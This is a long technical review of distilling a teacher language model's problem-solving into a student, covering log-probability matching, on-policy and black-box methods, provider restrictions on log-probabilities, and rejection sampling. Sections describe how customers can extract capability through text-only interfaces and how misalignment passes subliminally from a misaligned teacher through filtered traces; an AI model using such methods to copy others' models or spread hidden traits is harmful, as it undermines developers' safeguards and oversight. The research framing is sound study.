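# Distilling a teacher model's problem-solving quality, and how to detect, restrict or prevent it

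## What a student model can learn from a teacher

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers of large language models routinely use it to transfer much of a large model's ability to a smaller one that costs less to run. The practice is also disputed, because anyone who can buy access to a model can collect its answers and train on them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of doing this.

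A student model can learn to produce the same words as its teacher with the same probabilities, and it can learn to solve problems it previously could not. Close copying sometimes improves problem-solving too, but the two kinds of learning require different access to the teacher, and a measure that stops one may do little against the other.

### How a language model writes, and how developers train it

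A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. To produce text, the software samples (randomly draws) one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely tokens. At zero, it always picks the most likely one. At higher settings, the same model asked the same question ten times may give ten different solutions, some right and some wrong. Some interfaces return the logarithms of the probabilities, called log-probabilities, along with the text.

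Many current models write a long reasoning trace before they give their final answer. As the programmer Armin Ronacher points out, the trace is ordinary text that the model writes into a scratchpad.

Developers can train an existing model further through supervised fine-tuning, in which they give it example answers and adjust it so that each token of an example becomes more probable, given the tokens before it. This procedure does not check whether the examples are right. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards instead uses the model's own attempts. A checker returns 1 if the final answer matches a known solution, or if a program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. The reward does not depend on how an attempt is worded. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) describes a limitation of a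 widely used algorithm for this method. If a model makes eight attempts at a question and all of them fail, the question has no influence on the update.

Because sampling is random, researchers score models by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a problem one time in ten, its pass@1 on that problem is 10% and its pass@16 is about 81%. Averaged over many problems, the two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Kim and colleagues give a toy example with three questions, which one model solves with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.003, and another with probability 0.5 each. The first model has the higher pass@1, 60% against 50%, but with 256 attempts per question it reaches only about 85%, while the second reaches essentially 100%. So pass@1 measures how reliably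 a model solves problems, and pass@k at large k measures how many it can solve given many attempts.

A large k gives a model more chances to reach the right answer by luck. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by reading solutions by hand. For 24 of the 25 hardest school-mathematics questions that one base model got right at least once, at least one of its solutions had valid reasoning.

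### The same words, or more problems solved

Distribution matching is training that gives each next token, or each whole answer, the probability the teacher gives it. Quality transfer is the use of a teacher to raise a student's success on hard tasks, whether or not the two models' wording agrees. A single problem, hard for a small model, shows how far apart they can be:

*A function f on the positive numbers satisfies f(xy) = f(x)/y for all x and y, and f(30) = 20. What is f(40)?*

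Suppose the teacher usually derives a general formula. Putting x = 1 gives f(y) = f(1)/y, so f(x) = k/x for some constant k. Since f(30) = 20, k is 30 × 20 = 600, and f(40) = 600/40 = 15.

A student trained on thousands of the teacher's solutions might open with the teacher's phrases, derive k/x, and state that it will double-check, but then write k = 20/30 when it should have multiplied, and so answer 1/60. If the solution is 200 tokens long and the student's most likely token differs from the teacher's only at the division sign, the two models agree at 99.5% of positions even though the student's answer is wrong.

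Another student writes in one line that 40 is 30 × 4/3, so f(40) is 20 divided by 4/3, which is 15. The teacher would seldom begin like that, so a token-by-token comparison would rate this student a poor copy, even though it solved the problem. *The Distillation Game* (2026), a study of defences against copying, gives real examples of both routes for a problem of this form. The model's ordinary solution goes through k/x, while the one it wrote when the researchers were altering its output substitutes x = 30 and y = 4/3 directly.

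In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) had already distinguished an image classifier's agreement with its teacher, which they call fidelity, from its success on unseen examples, which they call generalization. In one experiment, they trained a student network to copy the predictions of a teacher with the same design, using more and more images. Agreement rose but accuracy fell, because the student had been more accurate than its teacher and a perfect copy can only match it. When they used a stronger teacher made of three combined networks, agreement and accuracy rose together, so close copying seems to help mainly when the teacher is much more accurate than the student. They also warn against reading too much into agreement, since two models that are right 75% and 95% of the time must agree on at least 70% of questions, even if neither was trained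 on the other.

In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) trained student language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 19 tasks. Distillation improved the smallest Qwen student's mathematics by 10.4% and the largest one's by 0.2%. How often a student gave the teacher's answer had no statistically significant relation to how well it did at mathematics. The researchers also found that good students often did not reproduce the teacher's reasoning, and they worry that the teacher's structured decision-making gets lost. Their measure is too limited to show such a loss. They scored reasoning by BLEU, a machine-translation metric that counts overlapping word sequences, and the one-line solution above would also score badly on it.

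Style, by contrast, passes over easily. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) counted how often a model backtracks, that is, abandons a line of thought and starts again. The student's base model did so 11.9 times per thousand tokens, and the 40,000 traces written by its teacher, Kimi K3, only 0.23 times. After fine-tuning the student's rate was 0.27. (The prompt had asked the teacher for concise traces, and the teacher had seen the recorded answers, so the habit belongs to that training set and perhaps not to Kimi K3 in general.)

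Whether copying a teacher's reasoning style helps a student depends on the task. *ReJump* (2025) finds that distilled models copy how the teacher explores and checks. This helps in the Game of 24, a number puzzle that rewards search, but on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the student may do worse than it did before distillation. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes small distilled models that repeat themselves and reflect for so long that they never reach an answer.

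Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, examined six students that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model R1. As a group, the students spread their effort much as R1 did, but they matched it poorly on which problems they reasoned about at length. Their correlation with R1 was 0.32, compared with 0.39 for the same models before distillation, a difference too small to be sure of. Hu and colleagues call the result superficial mimicry. Even so, the students' average accuracy across six kinds of reasoning task rose from 85.7% to 90.0% after distillation, and the smallest student's accuracy on syllogisms rose from 50% to 81%.

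Yue and colleagues tested whether distillation gives a student new abilities or only makes it more reliable with those it already has. They used pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, to compare a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with two versions of it, one trained further by reinforcement learning and the other on R1's reasoning traces. The reinforcement learning version solved more problems than the original on a single attempt, but the original solved more when both had enough attempts. The distilled version beat the original at every number of attempts tested. They conclude that distillation introduces new reasoning patterns.

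Kim and colleagues accept the observation but doubt the explanation. A teacher's answers carry knowledge as well as patterns of reasoning, and they tried to separate the two by training a 1.5-billion-parameter student only on questions it could already solve at least once in 256 attempts. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but its advantage over the base model vanished when both were allowed many attempts per problem. DeepSeek's own distilled model of the same size, trained on 800,000 of R1's responses, reached a pass@256 of 70.0% on the AIME 2025 competition, compared with 56.7% for the base model. They infer that new knowledge, rather than patterns of reasoning, widens the range of problems a student can solve. They may be right, but the evidence is thin. The competition has 30 problems, so the gap is only four problems. The comparison is also confounded, because the student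 restricted to familiar questions saw at most 30,000 responses, from a different teacher.

The ceiling on reinforcement learning need not be permanent either. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the ceiling to the blind spot described earlier, where the problems that most need a new approach yield no reward. A teacher can help with these problems, since one worked solution gives the student something to learn from when its own attempts earn no reward.

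### A word with two meanings

Both kinds of training are called distillation. In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean used "knowledge distillation" to mean training a small network to match a larger one's full set of output probabilities. A classifier's output of 70% "cat" and 25% "fox" gives the student more information than the label "cat" alone. Nathan Lambert notes in *Lecture 7* of a course on training language models that people now mostly mean training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that distillation for large language models is typically supervised fine-tuning on text the teacher wrote. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, prefers to call this synthetic data and holds that the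 original technique is impossible through a commercial interface, which does not reveal the necessary information.

The two meanings are related because a teacher's text is a sample from its probabilities. A student that trains on enough of this text drifts towards the teacher's distribution, including its turns of phrase. This is how the chemistry student acquired its rate of backtracking. Someone who wants to copy only the teacher's problem-solving will usually copy some of its style as well.

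Most distillation happens within one company and is uncontroversial. In the same post that accuses its rivals, Anthropic calls the method legitimate and says leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. Interconnects describes a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and attributes much of that lead to good internal distillation from Opus. Large developers also train separate specialist models, in areas such as mathematics or coding, and distil them all into one final model. Lambert gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro as an example. When the teacher belongs to someone else, distillation mostly happens earlier in training. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* places it chiefly in supervised fine-tuning on about a million prompts, which is followed by a long stretch of filtering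 and reinforcement learning.

### What a teacher can supply, and to whom

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) distinguishes supervisors that supply answers, judge responses, or give probabilities for the next token. A teacher can also provide reasoning traces and write new tasks.

| What the teacher supplies | In the example of f(40) | Transfer it mainly serves | Who can normally obtain it |
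|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | How strongly the teacher favours "600" after "k =", and what it ranks next | Distribution matching | Anyone who holds the model's weights; rarely customers of hosted reasoning models |
| Final answers | "15" | Quality transfer | Any customer |
| Reasoning traces | The derivation through k/x | Quality transfer, with much of the style | Anyone who holds the weights; customers of leading hosted models usually get a summary or nothing |
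| Grades | A verdict that k = 20/30 is the mistake | Quality transfer | Any customer |
| New tasks | A similar problem with other numbers | Quality transfer, through practice | Any customer |

Libon and colleagues write that log-probabilities were widely available early on, until many providers restricted them because of the risk of extraction. In a developer forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message from OpenAI's interface: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

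Access to a model's full reasoning traces can depend on whether the developer has published its weights, which lets people run it on their own machines. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass on the complete trace from gpt-oss, its open-weight model, and says that OpenAI's hosted models will not offer this for now. Anthropic's *extended thinking* documentation says that the Claude 4 models return a summary written by a separate model, and that customers who need the full text must contact the sales team. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned the full text to everyone.

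Grades and new tasks are harder to withhold because customers receive them as ordinary replies. A request to grade a solution against a list of criteria looks much like one a schoolteacher or software firm might send. Anthropic reports finding this kind of grading in the traffic it attributes to DeepSeek.

Even a customer who gets log-probabilities may struggle to use them. Matching them token by token requires the teacher and student to divide text into the same tokens, and models from different developers often do not. Lambert says this is part of the reason probability matching works well within a laboratory's own family of models.

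## Matching the teacher's token probabilities

Distribution matching began with small classifiers, whose developers could read every number the teacher produced. Later methods need less of the teacher's output, and some need only its text.

### Softened targets

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, turned a network's raw scores, or logits z, into probabilities q with a softmax function that includes a temperature T:

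q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

This is the same temperature that controls sampling, and raising it evens out the probabilities. Suppose a teacher classifying a handwritten 2 assigns a probability of one in a million to 3 and one in a billion to 7. The ratio shows that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7, but probabilities that small have almost no effect on training. At T = 20, if these were the only three digits, the probabilities would become 54% for 2, 27% for 3 and 19% for 7.

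The student trains at the same temperature to minimise

loss = a · T² · H(p, q) + b · H(y, q′), where H(p, q) = −Σ_i p_i log q_i.

Here p and q are the softened probabilities of teacher and student, y is the correct label, and q′ is the student's output at T = 1. The cross-entropy H is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the target's. The factor T² makes up for the weaker training signal at high temperatures. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with b considerably smaller than a.

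"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested this method on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146, but the smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's softened outputs. Some of that improvement may have come from the fact that the smaller network had no protection against overfitting when trained alone. A second experiment removed every 3 from the student's training images. After a correction for the student's resulting bias against 3s, it recognised 98.6% of those in the test, because it had learned about them from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

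For a language model, the same loss applies at every position in a text, over a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Whoever trains the student therefore needs the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position.

### Whole answers instead of single tokens

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, trained small translation models to match a teacher's probabilities for whole sentences. The exact loss is a sum over every possible translation y of a source sentence x:

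loss = −Σ_y p(y | x) log q(y | x).

No computer can go through every possible translation, so Kim and Rush kept only the best one the teacher could find by beam search, a procedure that extends several promising partial sentences at once. The loss then becomes −log q(ŷ | x), where ŷ is that translation. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on text the teacher wrote, and it doesn't require the teacher's probabilities.

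The single sentence used in place of the teacher's full distribution held, on average, only 1.3% of the teacher's probability in the German–English experiment and 2.3% in the Thai–English one. The best student still translated nearly as well as its teacher, and ran ten times as fast. A student can evidently learn much of a teacher's skill at a task from a small part of its distribution.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

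Researchers usually measure the remaining mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It gives different values in the two directions:

forward KL = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i), reverse KL = Σ_i q_i log(q_i / p_i).

Take a vocabulary of three tokens, with natural logarithms, so that the unit is the nat:

| Token | Teacher p | Student q | Part of forward KL | Part of reverse KL |
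|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.90 | −0.243 | 0.365 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.538 | −0.090 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.069 | −0.035 |
| Total | | | about 0.36 | about 0.24 |

The forward KL comes mostly from token B, which the teacher picks 30% of the time and the student hardly ever picks. The reverse KL comes from token A, to which the student gives too much probability, and it is lower because the teacher also gives A a high probability. If the teacher's probabilities are instead (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) and the student's are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the student picks the third token 20% of the time and the teacher only 1%. Forward KL is then only 0.18 and reverse KL is 0.43. Forward KL mainly penalises the student for leaving out things the teacher would write, while reverse KL mainly penalises it for writing things the teacher would not.

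*MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) argues that reverse KL suits language models better than forward KL. A small student cannot reproduce every way in which a large teacher might answer. If forward KL pushes it to cover them all, the student also assigns probability to text that the teacher would never produce. With reverse KL, the student can concentrate on a few of the teacher's most common answers. In the paper's experiments, this produced better answers than the standard losses. However, *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) reports that reverse KL can stay low while the student matches the teacher's other options poorly. This may matter little to someone who only wants problems solved, since one sound derivation is enough.

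A customer who fine-tunes a student on enough of the teacher's sampled answers reduces the forward KL without seeing the teacher's probabilities. Forward KL equals Σ p log p − Σ p log q, where p is the teacher's distribution and q is the student's. Only the second term depends on the student, and it equals the student's average loss on text sampled from the teacher.

In *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) start from this result and try to improve the samples. Their teacher is OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, and their student is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba. Trained on 50,000 mathematics solutions sampled at temperature 0.6, the student scored 71.9% on AIME 2025. With the same number sampled at temperature 1.0, which cover more of the teacher's distribution, it scored 76.1%, and with 100,000 it scored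 78.9%. Training on 50,000 solutions sampled at 0.6 and then on 50,000 sampled at 1.0 gave 81.3%.

They also favour solutions with many sentences to which the teacher gives a much higher probability than the student does. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in an example, including tokens to which the student already gives too high a probability, and these solutions contain fewer such tokens. At temperature 1.0, this selection raised the AIME 2025 score from 76.1% to 79.2%. The method requires the teacher's probability for each token the teacher wrote, but not for the alternative tokens.

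### The teacher scores the student's own text

A student that learns from the teacher's text is trained only to continue what the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Yan and colleagues had a fine-tuned student answer the questions it was trained on, with a limit of one and a half times the length of the teacher's solution. The longer the teacher's solution, the more often the student exceeded the limit.

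On-policy distillation lets the student write. The teacher then processes the student's text in one pass and returns the probability it would have given each token y_t. In the simplest version, the student's reward for that token is

r_t = log p(y_t) − log q(y_t).

For the teacher and student in the table, the reward is −0.41 for token A, 1.79 for B and 0.69 for C. Weighted by how often the student picks each token, the average reward is −0.24, which is the negative of the reverse KL. Raising the average reward therefore lowers the reverse KL, and the teacher only has to return one probability per token. But the student picks B just one time in twenty, so it rarely gets the correction it most needs. If the teacher also returns probabilities for tokens the student did not pick, the student can learn about B every time.

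A teacher can give bad text a high score. Gu and colleagues found that small students sometimes produced repeated phrases that the teacher rated highly. The uncorrected reward also favoured short replies so strongly that students began to return empty ones. To address these problems, they mixed some of the teacher's token choices into the student's writing and corrected the reward for length.

Large developers now use on-policy distillation to merge their specialist models. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, proposed using one teacher per subject. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, tested the method on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained separate copies by reinforcement learning on mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. A fresh copy of the starting model, the student, then attempted tasks from all three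 areas, and the specialist for each area scored the attempts. The student gained 91% to 95% of each specialist's improvement. When they instead fine-tuned the student on the specialists' text, it gained only 65% of the improvement in software engineering.

Developers differ in how much of the teacher's output they use:

- *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve teachers and the full vocabulary, with the reverse KL as the entire training objective.
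- DeepSeek-V4 has more than ten teachers and also uses the full vocabulary, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026).
- *Micius-Flash* (2026) uses forward KL on the teacher's 32 likeliest tokens and lumps the rest together.
- *Motif 3* (2026) uses only the log-probability of the token the student picked.

Ma and colleagues got similar results from one number per token and from the top 64 tokens, so the choice between them may matter less than it seems.

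The choice of teacher mattered far more. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that is better at mathematics. The student then scored 51.6% on AIME 2026, compared with 65.3% under the original specialist and 54.5% before any distillation. With the top-64 version, training collapsed and the score fell below 1%. At the start of training, the larger model's probabilities differed from the student's nearly five times as much as the specialist's did. This result shows that a better problem-solver can be a worse model to match, but it covers only one pair of models and one set of training settings, so it does not rule out learning from an outside teacher in this way.

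### Different tokenizers

Token-by-token matching is difficult when the teacher and student have different tokenizers, the components that cut text into tokens. If the teacher's tokenizer treats "derivation" as one token and the student's cuts it into "deriv" and "ation", the teacher provides no probability for "ation" that the student can be trained to match.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) handles teachers and students with different tokenizers by computing the loss only over the tokens that both vocabularies share. Yan and colleagues compare whole sentences, using the geometric mean of the token probabilities in each. That mean still depends on how the tokenizer splits the sentence. A sentence with a total probability of one in a million averages 0.25 per token if it is split into ten tokens and 0.50 if it is split into twenty. *Beyond Domain-Routed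 Supervision* (2026) cites newer work that extends on-policy distillation across tokenizers, so the obstacle is probably temporary, and methods that use only text avoid it.

### Doing without log-probabilities

On-policy distillation requires the teacher's probabilities for tokens the student generated, which an ordinary customer cannot get from an interface that returns only text.

| Method | Who writes the training text | What the teacher must return |
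|---|---|---|
| Softened targets | Any source | Scores for the whole vocabulary at every position |
| Sequence-level distillation | Teacher | Text |
| Yan and colleagues' selection of solutions | Teacher | Text, with the probability of each token in it |
| On-policy distillation | Student | At least the probability of each token the student wrote |
| Black-box on-policy distillation | Student | Text: its own answers, or judgements of the student's |

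*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses a third model, the discriminator, in place of the missing probabilities. The discriminator is trained to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's, and the student is rewarded for answers that the discriminator classifies as the teacher's. The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and only its text was available. On a test of chat quality scored by GPT-4o, a 14-billion-parameter student improved from 50.0 to 52.1, compared with 50.6 after plain fine-tuning and 51.7 for the teacher. The fine-tuned student scored lower even though its answers shared more word sequences with the teacher's.

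These gains are small, and chat quality is not the same as solving hard problems. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried the discriminator on competition mathematics, with GPT-5.2 as the teacher. It raised a 4-billion-parameter student's score on AIME 2024 from 24.2% to only 27.5%. When the teacher gave each attempt an overall score, the student reached 61.6%. It reached 65.0% with their own method, in which the teacher compares its answers with the student's, writes a list of criteria and marks each attempt against them. Most of the gain therefore comes from having the teacher judge the work, rather than from the criteria. A discriminator can probably succeed by recognising the teacher's style, without checking the mathematics.

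### Likely text and correct text

Hong and colleagues also compared their criteria with ordinary on-policy distillation, using an open-weight teacher whose probabilities they could read. The student's average score on four mathematics competitions rose from 15.6% to 32.8% with the probabilities and to 45.9% with the criteria. The on-policy methods all used the same training settings, which may have suited some better than others, but a further test points to a more fundamental reason for the gap. On a fixed pool of the student's attempts, the criteria scored a correct attempt above an incorrect one about 90% of the time, while the teacher's log-probabilities did so 35% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

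The problem about f(40) shows how this can happen. A student that writes k = 20/30 loses a lot of reward at the division sign, because the teacher gave multiplication a much higher probability there. Every later step follows correctly from that mistake, so the teacher may assign fairly high probability to the rest of the student's text, including the answer 1/60. The student with the one-line solution loses reward at its unusual opening, although its answer is right.

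A teacher that only scores the student's tokens does not have to work out that f(40) is 15. Its scores can show which of the student's steps it gives a low probability, but if none of the student's attempts contains a workable idea, one number per token will not supply one. Probabilities for the whole vocabulary provide more information because they show which token the teacher rates most likely at each point. Over many updates, this can lead the student towards the teacher's method.

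*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that students improved quickly under on-policy distillation and then levelled off or got worse, especially when teacher and student came from different model families. Letting the student make more attempts per question did not help. Results were better with a method that checks the final answer of each attempt and, only in attempts that score above average, uses the teacher's probabilities to decide which tokens get the most credit. This raised a 4-billion-parameter student's average score from 46.3% to 59.0%, three points higher than with plain on-policy distillation. For a student from a different family than the teacher, the advantage was 4.7 points.

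### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Matching can also transfer unwanted traits. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher to love owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences for format and fine-tuned a copy of the teacher's base model on them. This student then named owls as its favourite animal far more often. In another experiment, a teacher that was misaligned, meaning it tended to give harmful answers, wrote reasoning traces for mathematics problems. The student became misaligned even though the researchers kept only traces with correct answers and no visible sign of misalignment.

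The paper also proves that if teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the output is about. In experiments, traits mostly stopped passing from teacher to student when the two had different base models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did pass traits to each other, probably because both descend from the same checkpoint.

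Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) dispute how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, they attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the model's weights and training a small add-on. In their tests on models of 4 and 7 billion parameters, the effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also weakened when the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, differed between training and testing.

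Tang and colleagues nevertheless produced the effect without LoRA, in a model of 160 million parameters. They also found it, though far weaker, between models that shared neither starting weights nor architecture. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, typically by 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, 14% did, typically by 2.5 points. On-policy distillation also passed on preferences, even though the student wrote all the text. This is partly because the teacher's probabilities can favour "bear" where the student wrote something else. Leaving animal names out of the loss sharply reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

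A student can move measurably towards its teacher without becoming more capable. For example, a student trained on number sequences can pick up its teacher's liking for owls, but neither the sequences nor the preference helps it solve problems.

### Skills that matched outputs do not show

Two models can also give the same outputs but differ in what they are able to do. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only one on both languages until the KL divergence was close to zero. The bilingual model seemed from its outputs to have forgotten Korean, but when they fine-tuned both models on Korean text, it learned the language much faster than the English-only model. A third model, trained from random weights to match the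 same English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. They saw the same pattern with arithmetic, where the skills to forget were multiplication and division.

Lee and colleagues used distillation to remove unwanted skills more thoroughly. Standard unlearning methods train a model to stop showing a skill, but a little fine-tuning usually brings it back. When the researchers distilled such a model into a randomly initialised student, the student kept the wanted abilities and was much slower to relearn the unwanted ones.

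A hidden trait did pass to the student in the owl experiments, but there the teacher's preference for owls still affected its outputs, and the student began with the same weights. In the unlearning experiments, the teacher's outputs showed almost nothing of the suppressed skill, and the new student had no earlier training that could have supplied it. A copy trained from scratch therefore gains little of any ability that the teacher's outputs don't show. If the copy starts from a capable base model instead, it may have skills that no comparison of outputs reveals.

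## Transferring the quality of answers to hard tasks

A teacher can raise a student's success on hard tasks by supplying correct solutions, explaining its reasoning, grading the student's attempts, or writing tasks for the student to practise on. None of these requires the teacher's log-probabilities. Early students had less to learn from because their developers mostly trained them on whatever answers a chatbot gave.

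### The 2023 warning

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained student models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, much of it from conversations with ChatGPT that users had shared online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

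The results on tests of accuracy were very different. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20% before it trained on the conversations and 15% afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Training on more conversations did not improve scores on this test, a broad exam of academic knowledge, or a programming test, but using a larger base model did.

The students had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the untrained model also used a list 13% of the time and the student 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT used one 83% of the time. When asked how one learning algorithm improves on another, the student wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong.

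Narrower training worked much better. ChatGPT was given ten factual questions with answers and wrote 6,000 more like them. A 13-billion-parameter model trained only on these scored 27% on Natural Questions, which closed most of the gap to ChatGPT. So imitation could transfer ability when the training data covered the task, but general conversations included too few examples of most tasks.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers without a strong base model would gain more from building one than from imitation. They expected that a developer whose base model matched a rival's could easily copy the rival's behaviour. They also noted that they had not tried using the teacher's judgements for reinforcement learning. Their warning about imitation therefore applies to weak students trained on unselected answers.

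### What reasoning traces changed

A chatbot's short answer gives a result and perhaps a sentence of justification. A reasoning trace also gives the steps, including checks and abandoned attempts. These steps are little help with a question such as who sang a particular song, because there is nothing to work out. But in the problem about f(40), a student that learns to substitute x = 1 can use the same idea on other equations.

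*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) states that small models could be trained on long traces because models such as Gemini, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 showed them to users. DeepSeek's own distilled students, described earlier, learned from R1's responses without reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the smallest of these students, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored 9.3%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that requires more factual knowledge, the student scored lower than GPT-4o, at 33.8% against 49.9%. The 2023 warning still seems to hold for knowledge that a small student lacks.

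Since 2023, base models had also improved, and developers had begun choosing training questions for their difficulty. Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to choose the data, mostly with 31,600 examples each, and then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter student on 1.2 million examples. It scored 53% on AIME 2025, 15 points more than DeepSeek's own student of that size. Both students learned from reasoning traces, so much of this difference probably comes from the choice of questions and teacher, and from the amount of data.

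### Training on solutions that pass a checker

The developer starts with problems whose answers are known and asks the teacher to solve each one several times. A checker compares the final answers with the known ones, or runs the teacher's programs against tests, and the developer fine-tunes the student only on solutions that pass. Researchers call this rejection sampling. *HEAL* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the standard approach to reasoning distillation. DeepSeek also used it to train R1 itself. An updated version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that an intermediate model generated candidate solutions, and DeepSeek kept the best and mixed them with other material to make about 800,000 samples.

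Filtering gives the student a different target from the teacher's own distribution. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the teacher gives solution y to problem x, and let c(x, y) be 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if it is not. The filtered target is

p*(y | x) = p(y | x) · c(x, y) / Σ_y′ p(y′ | x) · c(x, y′).

The sum in the denominator is the teacher's success rate on the problem, and dividing by it makes the remaining probabilities add up to one again. Suppose a teacher solves the f(40) problem only 20% of the time:

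| Teacher's solution | Probability before filtering | Probability after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, through k/x | 15% | 75% |
| Correct, in one line | 5% | 25% |
| Wrong | 80% | 0% |

A student that matched the filtered target perfectly would solve this problem every time, although its teacher fails four times in five. The developer needs the teacher to succeed only once, and the probability of at least one success in eight tries (pass@8) is 1 − 0.8^8, or about 0.83.

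| Teacher's success rate on a problem | At least one correct in 8 tries | At least one correct in 64 tries | Average number correct in 8 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | about 100% | 4 |
| 20% | 83% | about 100% | 1.6 |
| 5% | 34% | 96% | 0.4 |
| 1% | 8% | 47% | 0.08 |

A student can therefore exceed its teacher's average, because that average includes failed attempts, which filtering removes from the student's training data. The share of training problems that the teacher solves at least once limits how well the student can do on them. For R1 on AIME 2024, Guo and colleagues report 79.8% for a single attempt and 90.0% for at least one success in 64. Whether the student also does better on new problems depends on what the correct solutions have in common. If the teacher tends to succeed when it checks its division, the filtered solutions will contain more such checks, and the student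 can learn to make them on other problems.

R1's development offers weak evidence that this happens. The intermediate model that generated the candidate solutions scored 74.0% on AIME 2024, and the next version, fine-tuned on the selected solutions, scored 78.1%. But the gain is only about one problem, and the fine-tuning data also included other material. On MATH-500 the score fell slightly, from 95.9% to 95.4%.

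A checker that looks only at the final answer also accepts solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a teacher that reasons soundly in 20% of its attempts and guesses in the rest will guess correctly in another 20%, so half the solutions that pass are unsound. The problem is much smaller for AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999.

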